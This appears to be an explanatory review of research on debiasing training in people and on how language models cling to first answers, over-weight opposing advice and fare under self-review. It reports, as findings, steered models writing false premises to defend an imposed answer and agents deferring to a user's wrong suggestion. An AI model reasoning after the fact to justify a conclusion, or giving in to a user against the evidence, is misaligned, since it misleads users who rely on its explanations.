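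The effect may have lasted for weeks, but the evidence is thin. Of the 125 students who had played no more than 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent raced, compared with 63.2 percent of the 57 who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference is not statistically significant, but with groups of this size the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the training could have lost a good part of its effect by then. Sellier and colleagues did not compare the later group with the untrained students. The later group's rate is 9 points lower (36 of 57 against 78 of 108), but with so few students that gap is not significant either.

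Whether students trained before the case depended on when they were booked, not on random assignment. Keen or careful students might have booked early and done better anyway. The trained students scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, though the game itself might have caused that. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for this test, grades, work experience and other differences. It also appeared among students who played within three days before or after the case. Of those who played before it, 48.0 percent raced, compared with 72.7 percent of those who played after it. People who book sessions a few days apart probably don't differ much, so this comparison is fairly reassuring about the immediate effect. It includes nobody from the later group, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

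In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The game therefore seems to have worked by making people less inclined to come up with reasons for their view, unlike the exercises in the previous section, which asked people to think of reasons against it. However, the students may have written their justifications to suit a choice they had already made.

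A harder problem is that the tempting answer in this case was always wrong, because no student received a version in which the engine was safe and racing was the better choice. Training that only made people more cautious would therefore have looked like success. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, and the researchers found that confidence did not account for the effect. That finding does not rule out caution, since a person can be sure of a decision and still dislike risk. Addressing the worry that training makes people abandon useful rules of thumb would take a second case in which racing was the right choice, although Sellier and colleagues say in their 2024 article that this result addresses it.

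The experiment answers part of Kahneman's objection. Students applied something they had learned from a detective game to a decision about engines, in another room, for another teacher, with nothing to remind them. But they worked alone, with the data in front of them and an assignment to write, which is much calmer than an argument. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned only a narrow technique, looking for disconfirming evidence whenever they see a hypothesis to test, and that their broader tendency to favour what they already believe had not changed. Even that technique would be useful if people applied it without a prompt.

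### The average effect across trials

A single field experiment could find an effect by chance. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review, covering 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect of training on the likelihood of committing a bias was g = 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), based on 160 results from 41 of the studies.

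The statistic g, called Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (average bias without training − average bias with training) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small studies. For two groups of 20, J is 0.98. On a bias test where untrained students average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, a g of 0.26 means that trained students average about 45. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student is less biased than about 60 percent of untrained students, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect. A randomly chosen trained student would be less biased than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57 percent of the time.

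The racing experiment is more consistent with these findings than its headline suggests. Its result is about 0.33 when a standard formula is used to convert yes-or-no outcomes into the same units. The much larger figures from Morewedge and colleagues compare people with their own earlier scores, not with an untrained group, so they aren't comparable to 0.26.

Even 0.26 may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues found some risk of publication bias and judged every study to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted its result. They also say it is not yet known whether the learning is deep or transfers beyond the classroom.

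In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the review, members of the team write that education hardly changed confirmation bias, even though students could understand it intellectually. They still think that changing it must be possible, but are less confident that they know how. The two experiments with *Missing* suggest that training can reduce the bias. They may have succeeded because the game gave long, personal feedback, or they may have looked successful partly because one lacked an untrained group and the other did not assign students at random.

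### Admitting bias without reducing it

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to distrust a common way of judging a course, which is whether it made people see their own failings. The researchers trained 71 experts who help a European government estimate risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorism, more than half of all such analysts in the country. They also trained 118 master's students in related subjects. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise on the same racing case, used this time as a lesson.

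Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in analysts and students, although the analysts had less of it to begin with. The researchers had no untrained group for comparison. They repeated the tests straight after the lesson, so they did not measure retention.

They also asked participants how biased they were compared with the average person. Before the training, both groups thought they were less biased than average, and afterwards they thought so a little less. But in both groups, the correlation between this change and the change in how biased they actually were was close to zero. People's views of their own bias also didn't correlate with how biased they were, either before or after the training.

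The study could have missed a weak link, since only 56 analysts completed both tests and some of the scales were not very reliable. Still, the finding agrees with earlier research that Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite. It implies that a trainee who says "I see now how biased I am" may be sincere and still reason exactly as before, much as a model can hedge without revising its explanation.

Other trials show the same separation when whole groups are compared. Clegg and colleagues, in a trial summarised by Korteling and colleagues, found that a training video had no effect on confirmation bias, yet eight weeks later viewers rated themselves as less superior to their peers. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, the game's effect on the bias blind spot barely faded over eight weeks, from 0.98 to 0.89, while its effect on confirmation bias fell by almost half.

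Knowledge of bias is also an unreliable measure of how much training reduces bias. Morewedge and colleagues tested how well people could recognise and tell apart the three biases, on a scale from 0 to 100. The video raised the average score from 35 to 69, while the game raised it only from 36 to 59, even though the game reduced the biases more. After eight weeks, both groups' averages had dropped to about 50.

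Self-reports of changed behaviour have the same weakness. Four weeks after training in statistical errors, Aczel and colleagues asked participants whether they remembered deciding anything differently because of it. Of those who had practised with analogies, 58 percent said yes, compared with 32 percent of those who had learned definitions. Korteling and colleagues do not count this as transfer, because nobody observed the decisions. The racing case avoids this problem because people make a choice that reveals their bias before anyone asks them about it.

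### What the longer-lasting training had in common

The table compares the kinds of training. "Latest test" is the longest delay after which the researchers discussed here measured an effect.

| Training | Latest test | What remained | How far it carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture or slides | 4 weeks | Reduced gains, unless combined with a game | No test outside the training setting |
| Video | 12 weeks | Large gains on some biases, little or none on confirmation bias | Similar test questions |
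| Game with personal feedback | 12 weeks | About half of the first gain on confirmation bias at 8 weeks | Untaught kinds of problem, and one unannounced case |
| Lessons in statistics | A few weeks | Modest gains, with most students not applying the rule | Everyday problems on other subjects |
| Critical thinking class | 16 months | Large gains on four rules | New questions in the same format |
| Forecasting training | Months of forecasting | Accuracy 6 to 11 percent better | Real events, with participants aware of the scoring |

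The training with lasting effects gave people practice. Players of *Missing* made eight decisions that invite confirmation bias and then solved further problems, and the critical thinking students practised for a whole semester. Both groups also received feedback on their own mistakes, which a lecture or video cannot provide. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* reports that students learned most when they made a decision, saw their own bias in it and found out immediately where they had gone wrong.

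The other common feature is varied problems. *Missing* uses logic puzzles, cakes and interviews to teach the same lesson, and Bishop and colleagues' students had to recognise one rule in many problems that looked different. A person who has seen a rule in only one setting may never notice that it applies in another. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a news release on the review by Swaryandini and colleagues, training on a range of biases also helped students more than training on one.

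Researchers have rarely varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. The games that did better than videos offered more practice and feedback, and *Missing* also took twice as long as the video. Repetition has the most direct evidence, and its benefits can be slow to appear. Clegg and colleagues had some people play a debiasing game once and others play it twice, seven to ten days apart. The second session made no significant difference to confirmation bias that day, but eight weeks later the people who had played twice had kept more of their improvement.

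## How language models hold on to their first answer

The debiasing game *Missing* seems to have acted on one step, the search for reasons to support a choice. Training a language model to reconsider also has to act on some step, and there are several candidates. A model might settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, or become more confident once the answer appears in the conversation. It might run tests that could not expose a mistake, or keep its answer even after a result contradicts it. Researchers have studied all of these, but mostly in different models, so together the findings don't explain how any one model goes wrong.

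### An answer before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer in its internal state before the model wrote any reasoning. They used five small models from 2024, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, or whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

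As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the final colon, when the model had processed the question but written nothing. They then built a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations. Using 500 questions of each kind, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for those it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other:

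w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The more closely the activations for a new question point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. Cox and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In all five models, the probe scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgments, but 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also tended to help most on logic, where it raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. These models apparently have an answer ready when a question is easy, and work out more of the answer in writing when the question is harder.

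A successful probe shows that the answer can be predicted from the activations, but the model might not use that information. Cox and colleagues tested this by steering, which means altering activations while the model writes. On questions the model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of w at every new token to push a yes towards no or a no towards yes. They compared this with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w. Random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if they reduced the model to guessing. Pushes along w flipped more answers than random ones in all five models, so the direction influences what the model concludes.

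The written reasoning sometimes changed to suit the new answer. One model, steered towards accepting a statement about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Both patterns look like defending an answer instead of deriving one. However, a judging model classified a sample of 200 flipped answers and found that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, so much of the text was poor reasoning. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some flips may have come from steering those last few tokens.

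A model's early answer is also easier to overturn than the probe scores might suggest. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, the model kept its answer at least 80 percent of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer, between 10 and 78 percent of answers changed. All of the original answers were right, so the models could answer without their reasoning but would also abandon a right answer for a bad argument.

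The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, a 2025 OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The probe was weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models make more of their decisions during the written reasoning. This evidence comes from one model, and their steering method may not suit it, but early commitment could well be a smaller part of the problem in models trained to reason.

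### Attachment to a visible answer

A model can normally see its first answer when it reconsiders a question. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured what difference this makes. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each.
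2. They ask the question again, and either show the model its first answer or replace it with "xx".
3. They add advice from another model, which gives the same answer, the opposite answer or none. The prompt states how often this adviser is right, from 50 to 100 percent. The adviser does not exist, so the researchers control both its answer and its stated accuracy.
4. The model gives its final answer.

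Researchers can hide a model's first answer from it because the model's only record of that answer is the text in its context. They couldn't run this experiment on people, who would remember their first answer even if it were hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model that Google released in 2025, on 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. The model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when they hid its first answer and in 13.1 percent when they showed it. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. It changed a hidden answer about 12 percent of the time, going by the published averages, which is roughly how often two attempts at the same question differ by chance.

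A model that is unsure between two cities' latitudes may as well stick to its first answer, but the change in its confidence is harder to defend. Without advice, the model's second-round confidence was almost exactly what it should have been if its first answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible. The model had been told nothing new about the city, so it was treating its own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

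The researchers then tested other explanations. They checked whether the model was just copying by asking which of two numbers was even and planting the wrong answer as the model's own. The model corrected the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time, so it was usually still processing the question. They also checked whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, and the effect of seeing the first answer remained.

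The effect of showing the answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues said that it came from another model, with change rates of 31.3 percent when the answer was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was shown. They conclude that models hold on to an answer because it is their own. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* supports the conclusion with six open-weight models, which gave up to 26 percent higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate.

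### Too much weight on opposing advice

The same experiment also found the opposite weakness. Advice from a source of known accuracy is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change a belief. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser who is right with probability q names the other option, its confidence should become

p′ = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

If a model is 80 percent confident in an answer and receives opposing advice from an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, its confidence should fall to about 63 percent, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence to about 37 percent and make it switch answers. It gave agreeing advice only about 1.1 times the correct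 weight.

An adviser who is right half the time gives no useful information on a question with two options, and the prompt said that 50 percent was chance. The model still switched more often than not when it had been less than 77 percent sure. With an adviser who was right 60 percent of the time, that threshold rose to 92 percent, although by Bayes' rule the model should have switched only when it was less than 60 percent sure.

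The table shows how often each model changed its answer after opposing advice. The last column shows how much its confidence changed when its first answer was hidden, as a multiple of the correct change.

| Model | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer shown | Weight on opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
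| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Probabilities not available |

Stubbornness and over-yielding can therefore exist in the same model and partly cancel each other out. When Gemma 3 12B saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was only about 9 points too high. In GPT-4o, the advice had the stronger effect, and confidence in the first answer was 25 points too low. Seeing a model keep or drop its answer once is thus weak evidence about either tendency.

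These figures come from a July 2025 preprint, and a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Tests that could separate two causes

An agent in a real investigation rarely has an adviser, so it has to decide what to test and interpret the results itself. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on this task in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Each agent received a simulated organism with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, had pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. It then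 had to commit to a diagnosis of the fault before proposing a treatment.

Every model was better at treating organisms than at explaining them. Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed 55 percent of them. A gene further along the chain can compensate for a fault elsewhere, so a treatment can work even if the explanation behind it is false.

The researchers could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they could identify which experiments would give different results under the true fault and under a rival that also fitted the initial symptoms. Of the 6,596 experiments that agents ran on organisms with such rivals, 24.1 percent could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2 percent expected from random choice. A figure near 100 percent would be unrealistic, because the agents did not know the true fault and early experiments have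 to be exploratory. But an agent that was deliberately comparing explanations should beat chance by more than five points. Gogleva and colleagues liken this weak preference for informative tests to the confirmation bias that Jhaveri and colleagues found when they gave models Wason's number task.

Poor choice of tests still explains little of the failure, because most agents found the evidence anyway. In 91 percent of sessions where an experiment could separate the two rival causes, the agent ran at least one such experiment, usually with many other experiments still to come. It gave the right diagnosis in only 30 percent of those sessions. One agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008, but the agent ran more experiments and then blamed G008.

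### Results that models could not interpret

Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the records of past investigations and varied the amount of help to find out why the models left evidence unused. The table shows the range of accuracy across models.

| What the model received | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
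| A full record, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.88–1.00 |
| A full record and two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| A full record only | 0.37–0.77 |
| A live investigation of the same organisms | 0.09–0.58 |

The models could find a decisive result among about 20 others and draw the right conclusion from it, as long as someone told them what results to expect from each cause. When they had to work that out themselves, the weakest did about as well as guessing at random between the two causes.

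Attachment may not explain why the agent in the case of G008 kept a contradicted diagnosis, because models made the same kind of error when they read a record and had no diagnosis of their own to defend. Many of the agents probably did not realise that a result contradicted their diagnosis. Attachment may have contributed to the lower accuracy in live investigations, but those agents also had to collect their own evidence, and some collected too little.

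When Gogleva and colleagues supplied the predictions, assigned models a hypothesis and showed them a result that contradicted it, every model dropped the hypothesis at least 94 percent of the time. Models were much worse at recognising when a result could not distinguish between two causes. When the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, models often chose whichever was numerically closer to the result. They dropped the assigned hypothesis without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases, depending on the model. Encouraging these models to revise more readily could therefore raise the break rate.

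Successful agents had usually tested the true cause in both directions, by raising it and by lowering it. Agents were right in 71 percent of the sessions where they did this, compared with 4 percent of those where they tested it in only one direction. Testing in both directions might be worth teaching, since opposite changes to one gene give results that are easy to compare. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly.

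### Evidence that an agent has to look up

A search agent can also go wrong earlier, by never finding the evidence against its answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated three failures: the search does not return the evidence, the agent does not open it, or the agent opens it but still answers wrongly. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which are newer than the ones Gogleva and colleagues tested. The agents searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so they could not rely on memory.

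In some trials, the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell compared with trials in which the user suggested no answer. Counter-evidence means documents that support the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
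| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the evidence, perhaps because they put the user's suggested name into their queries and the search tool matched keywords. Qwen3-Next often had the right document in its results but did not open it. The last three models opened nearly as much counter-evidence as before but made more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

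The user supplied the wrong idea, so these losses may reflect trust or deference as much as confirmation bias. When the agent stated its own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The table is therefore better evidence of where an investigation can go wrong than of how strongly models favor their own ideas.

Another experiment gave agents a record of ten searches along a dead end. Qwen3-Next then tried a productive line of search in 23.5 percent of trials, compared with 87 percent after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models, including Opus 5, showed the same effect much more weakly. Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference, whereas ownership seemed decisive for visible answers. Perhaps agents take cues about what to do next from past searches regardless of who did them,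 while their confidence in an answer depends more on its source.

The order of search results also affected Opus 5's answers. When two documents disagreed, it was 26 points more likely to adopt the wrong answer if the document supporting that answer came first. It never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where the wrong document came first but it also opened the right one. Agents in this experiment had only three searches or document openings per question, so reading both documents used up most of that limit.

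### A contradiction stated outright

The benchmark in *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't", with invented words in place of birds and penguins. The model receives new facts one at a time, so it doesn't need to search for them. After each fact, it says whether a claim still holds, and in part of the benchmark it also says whether the fact strengthened or weakened the claim.

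The measure of bias covers cases where the model has just accepted the claim. It subtracts the model's accuracy when the next fact defeats the claim from its accuracy when the next fact supports it. This gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. It reached 0.935 for GPT-5.1 on general rules with exceptions, where the model correctly withdrew its acceptance after only 3.5 percent of defeating facts.

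Confirmation bias is only one possible reason for a model to score higher on supporting facts than on defeating ones. A model that ignored every new fact would score perfectly on supporting facts and zero on defeating ones, without favouring either. Applying an exception may also be harder than accepting a confirmation. The benchmark does show that models often keep an answer after being explicitly told the fact that overturns it.

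Some models appeared to notice the contradiction but not act on it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 percent of defeating facts as weakening the claim but changed its answer after only 20.3 percent. But it answered before labelling, so it may have recognized each fact's effect too late to use it. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for five other models. Four of them became much worse at labelling, and most became more biased in their answers. A model's ability to label a fact correctly therefore depends on whether it labels before or after answering, and is weak evidence that it understood the contradiction all along.

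The clearest improvement came from letting a model reason before answering. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, can run with or without extended thinking, which is a long stretch of reasoning before the reply. On general rules with exceptions, its gap was 0.670 without extended thinking and 0.008 with it. On problems where members of a category inherit its properties, the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.07. The weights are the same in both modes, so the bias was not a fixed property of the model. But extra reasoning does not guarantee that a model will revise its first answer. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap was almost zero on inherited properties but 0.668 on general rules.

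### Where a remedy would have to act

How a model uses evidence looks like the most important stage to change. Even in the small models where researchers have measured early commitment best, it gives way to a contrary argument, including a bad one. Hiding a model's visible answer or attributing it to someone else easily weakens the model's attachment to it. This removes some unjustified confidence, but it also removes the model's protection against bad advice. Gemma 3 12B gave in to opposing advice 85 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden.

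Choosing better tests would help only if the model could use the results. Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The GPT-5.6 models found more counter-evidence and became more accurate, as expected if their main problem was finding it. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points even though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points.

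To use evidence well, a model has to work out what its explanation and a rival each predict, and change its answer only if the result fits the rival better. In the tests on simulated organisms, the models were weakest at working out those predictions, which takes skill more than willingness to doubt. An agent could sincerely question its belief that G008 was at fault and still not see that three of its own experiments were already evidence against that belief.

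## What happens when a model is asked to reconsider

The simplest remedy is to ask a model to review its answer without giving it new information or training. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Two methods from 2023 made the idea popular, according to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026). In Self-Refine, a model criticises its output and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed a task writes an explanation of the failure and reads it before trying again.

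Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of the reported gain from reconsidering had other causes. Reflexion and a similar method used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model reconsidered only its wrong answers and the break rate had to be zero. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent with this help, but fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review without it. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89.0 percent after a second. After two such reviews, every model was less accurate than at the start on every test.

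Self-Refine had a different problem. On a constrained writing task, its review prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the task, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before review and 75.1 after.

### People and models with the same second chance

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people. In the first pass, each person or model answered a question. In the second, they saw the question again with an earlier answer and could keep or change it. They worked on three tasks:

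- IMDb-Rating: estimate the score from 1 to 10 that goes with a film review (908 reviews).
- MalAlgoQA: read a maths question and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and pick which of four explanations leads to that answer (709 questions).
- TISER: answer questions about the order and timing of events in a text (250 questions).

The people were non-expert online workers in India, about 10 to 15 per task. The table shows how much performance changed after revision, relative to the first pass. For film ratings, a positive number means the average squared error fell.

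| | Film ratings | Matching explanations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| Mistral Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |

People improved on all three tasks, and no model did. On film ratings and the order of events, people started behind all five models, so they had more room to improve. The fairest comparison is on matching explanations, where people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at about 83 percent. People rose to 88.0 percent, while Claude fell to 81.5. People also revised less often than the models, and more of their changes were improvements.

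The wording of the request explains some of the models' loss of accuracy. It described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's tendency to stick with its own answer disappears when the prompt attributes that answer to someone else, so this experiment hardly tests that tendency. Tao and colleagues also tried a neutral request on the film ratings, telling models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then revised far less, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

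An appendix repeats the explanation-matching task five times with each of two newer models. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2's from 84.2 to 83.1. Both drops are small, and GPT-5-mini had few errors left to correct. The appendix does not cover the other two tasks.

### Comparison with a fresh attempt

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some would change even if it never saw its first answer. Tao and colleagues therefore ran each of the five original models ten times in two ways. The model either reviewed its first answer or answered the question again without seeing that answer. If reading the first answer helps, the reviewed answers should be better than the fresh ones.

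On film ratings, all five models did worse with review, and their errors were 8 to 29 percent larger. On matching explanations, four models showed no significant difference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9 percent with review and 82.9 percent without. On the order of events, the same four models showed no significant difference, but Claude did better with review, scoring 54.8 percent rather than 53.0 percent.

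That last result contradicts the paper's statement that review never significantly beat a fresh attempt. Its p-value is 0.002, which remains significant after a strict correction for 15 comparisons. But the gain is only four or five questions out of 250, and we can't tell from repeated runs on the same questions whether it would hold for new ones.

Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that a model ignored its first answer. Tao and colleagues report that on matching explanations, models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, and take this as a sign that the models detect their errors. But fresh attempts can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always gets 100 easy questions right and has a 50 percent chance on each of 100 hard ones. It first gets 150 right and 50 wrong. A fresh attempt changes about 25 of the 50 wrong answers and 25 of the 150 right ones. The model has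 changed wrong answers three times as often as right ones without detecting any errors, and its accuracy is still 75 percent. A ratio of 21 is harder to explain this way, but a fair test of detection would compare it with the ratio for fresh attempts.

The experiment had no such control for people, who improved in the second pass while models did not. People may have improved because they read their first answers critically, or just because they had more practice at the task by their second try.

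A review that calls the model several times needs a control that uses as much compute. Huang and colleagues had copies of one model debate maths problems, using nine responses per problem, and the debates reached 83.0 percent accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2 percent. Likewise, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models did better by starting again without looking at their earlier programs than by repairing them. The result can change when the model gets outside information. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models received the error messages from their failed programs, and for three of the four models tested, repair matched or beat independent attempts while using fewer tokens.

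### Can a model learn anything from its own answer?

Tao and colleagues argue that review without outside information cannot bring a model closer to the truth. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and A the model's first answer. The model produced A from X and its fixed weights, so once X is known, A reveals nothing more about Y:

H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains for an ideal reasoner who knows whatever stands to the right of the bar.

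The equation is correct, but it does not show that review is useless. A maths question determines its answer, so H(Y | X) is zero from the start and an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty to remove. If the argument ruled out gains from review, it would also rule out gains from working through a problem step by step. Yet in experiments by Cox and colleagues, written reasoning greatly improved a model's answers on logic. The people in the experiment also improved when they revised their own answers without outside information.

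The argument overlooks limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message. In standard information theory, the message contains the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else has to decrypt it before they can use it, so computation can "create usable information". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise objects that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

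A first answer can help a limited reasoner because checking a candidate is often easier than finding one. Someone asked for a factor of 8,051 might guess 83. The guess adds no information beyond what the number already determines, but one division shows that it is right (8,051 = 83 × 97). If they had guessed 87, the division would leave a remainder, and they would know to try another number.

The measure that Tao and colleagues use allows for such gains. It is cross-entropy, which for a single question is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Averaged over many questions, it has two parts:

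cross-entropy = H(Y | X) + D.

D is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the model's probabilities differing from those of an ideal reasoner. Review cannot reduce H(Y | X), but it can reduce D. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, cross-entropy falls by log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, even though the model has received no new information. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that on multiple-choice questions this measure just restates the probability of a correct answer. Their near-zero gains therefore repeat the accuracy result and don't separately confirm the theory.

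The experiment's format also left models little room to reason. They had to reply with an answer and a comment of one or two sentences. People could think before typing, but a model without a separate reasoning stage does most of its step-by-step work in the text it writes. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before replying, yet it improved no more consistently than the other models, so the short format can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also offered little to check, since no calculation can confirm, for example, that a film review deserves a 7.

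### When a second look helps

Review works much better when the model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested review on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for a set of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Finding such a set can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. The same models also answered multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy before and after review, with repair and break rates calculated from the published outcomes.

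| Model | Puzzles: accuracy | Repair / break rate | Expert exam: accuracy | Repair / break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% / 6% | 10% → 13% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% / 0% | 11% → 14% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% / 1% | 14% → 20% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% / 1% | 17% → 24% | 19% / 52% |

Accuracy rose on both tests. On the puzzles, models corrected at least half of their errors and kept nearly all their right answers. On the exam, they lost more than half of their right answers, and accuracy rose only because they had started with so few. Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which the models would also have lost by answering again from scratch.

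The study had no control in which the model tried the puzzles again from scratch. But a fresh attempt would leave average accuracy unchanged, so something else must explain the rise from 35 to 65 percent, such as real checking, extra reasoning or a better prompt in the second round.

The effect of review also depends on how difficult people consider the question. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) found that review began to do harm once a model's first answers were right about 20 percent of the time on easy questions, about 30 percent on medium ones, and about 50 percent on hard ones.

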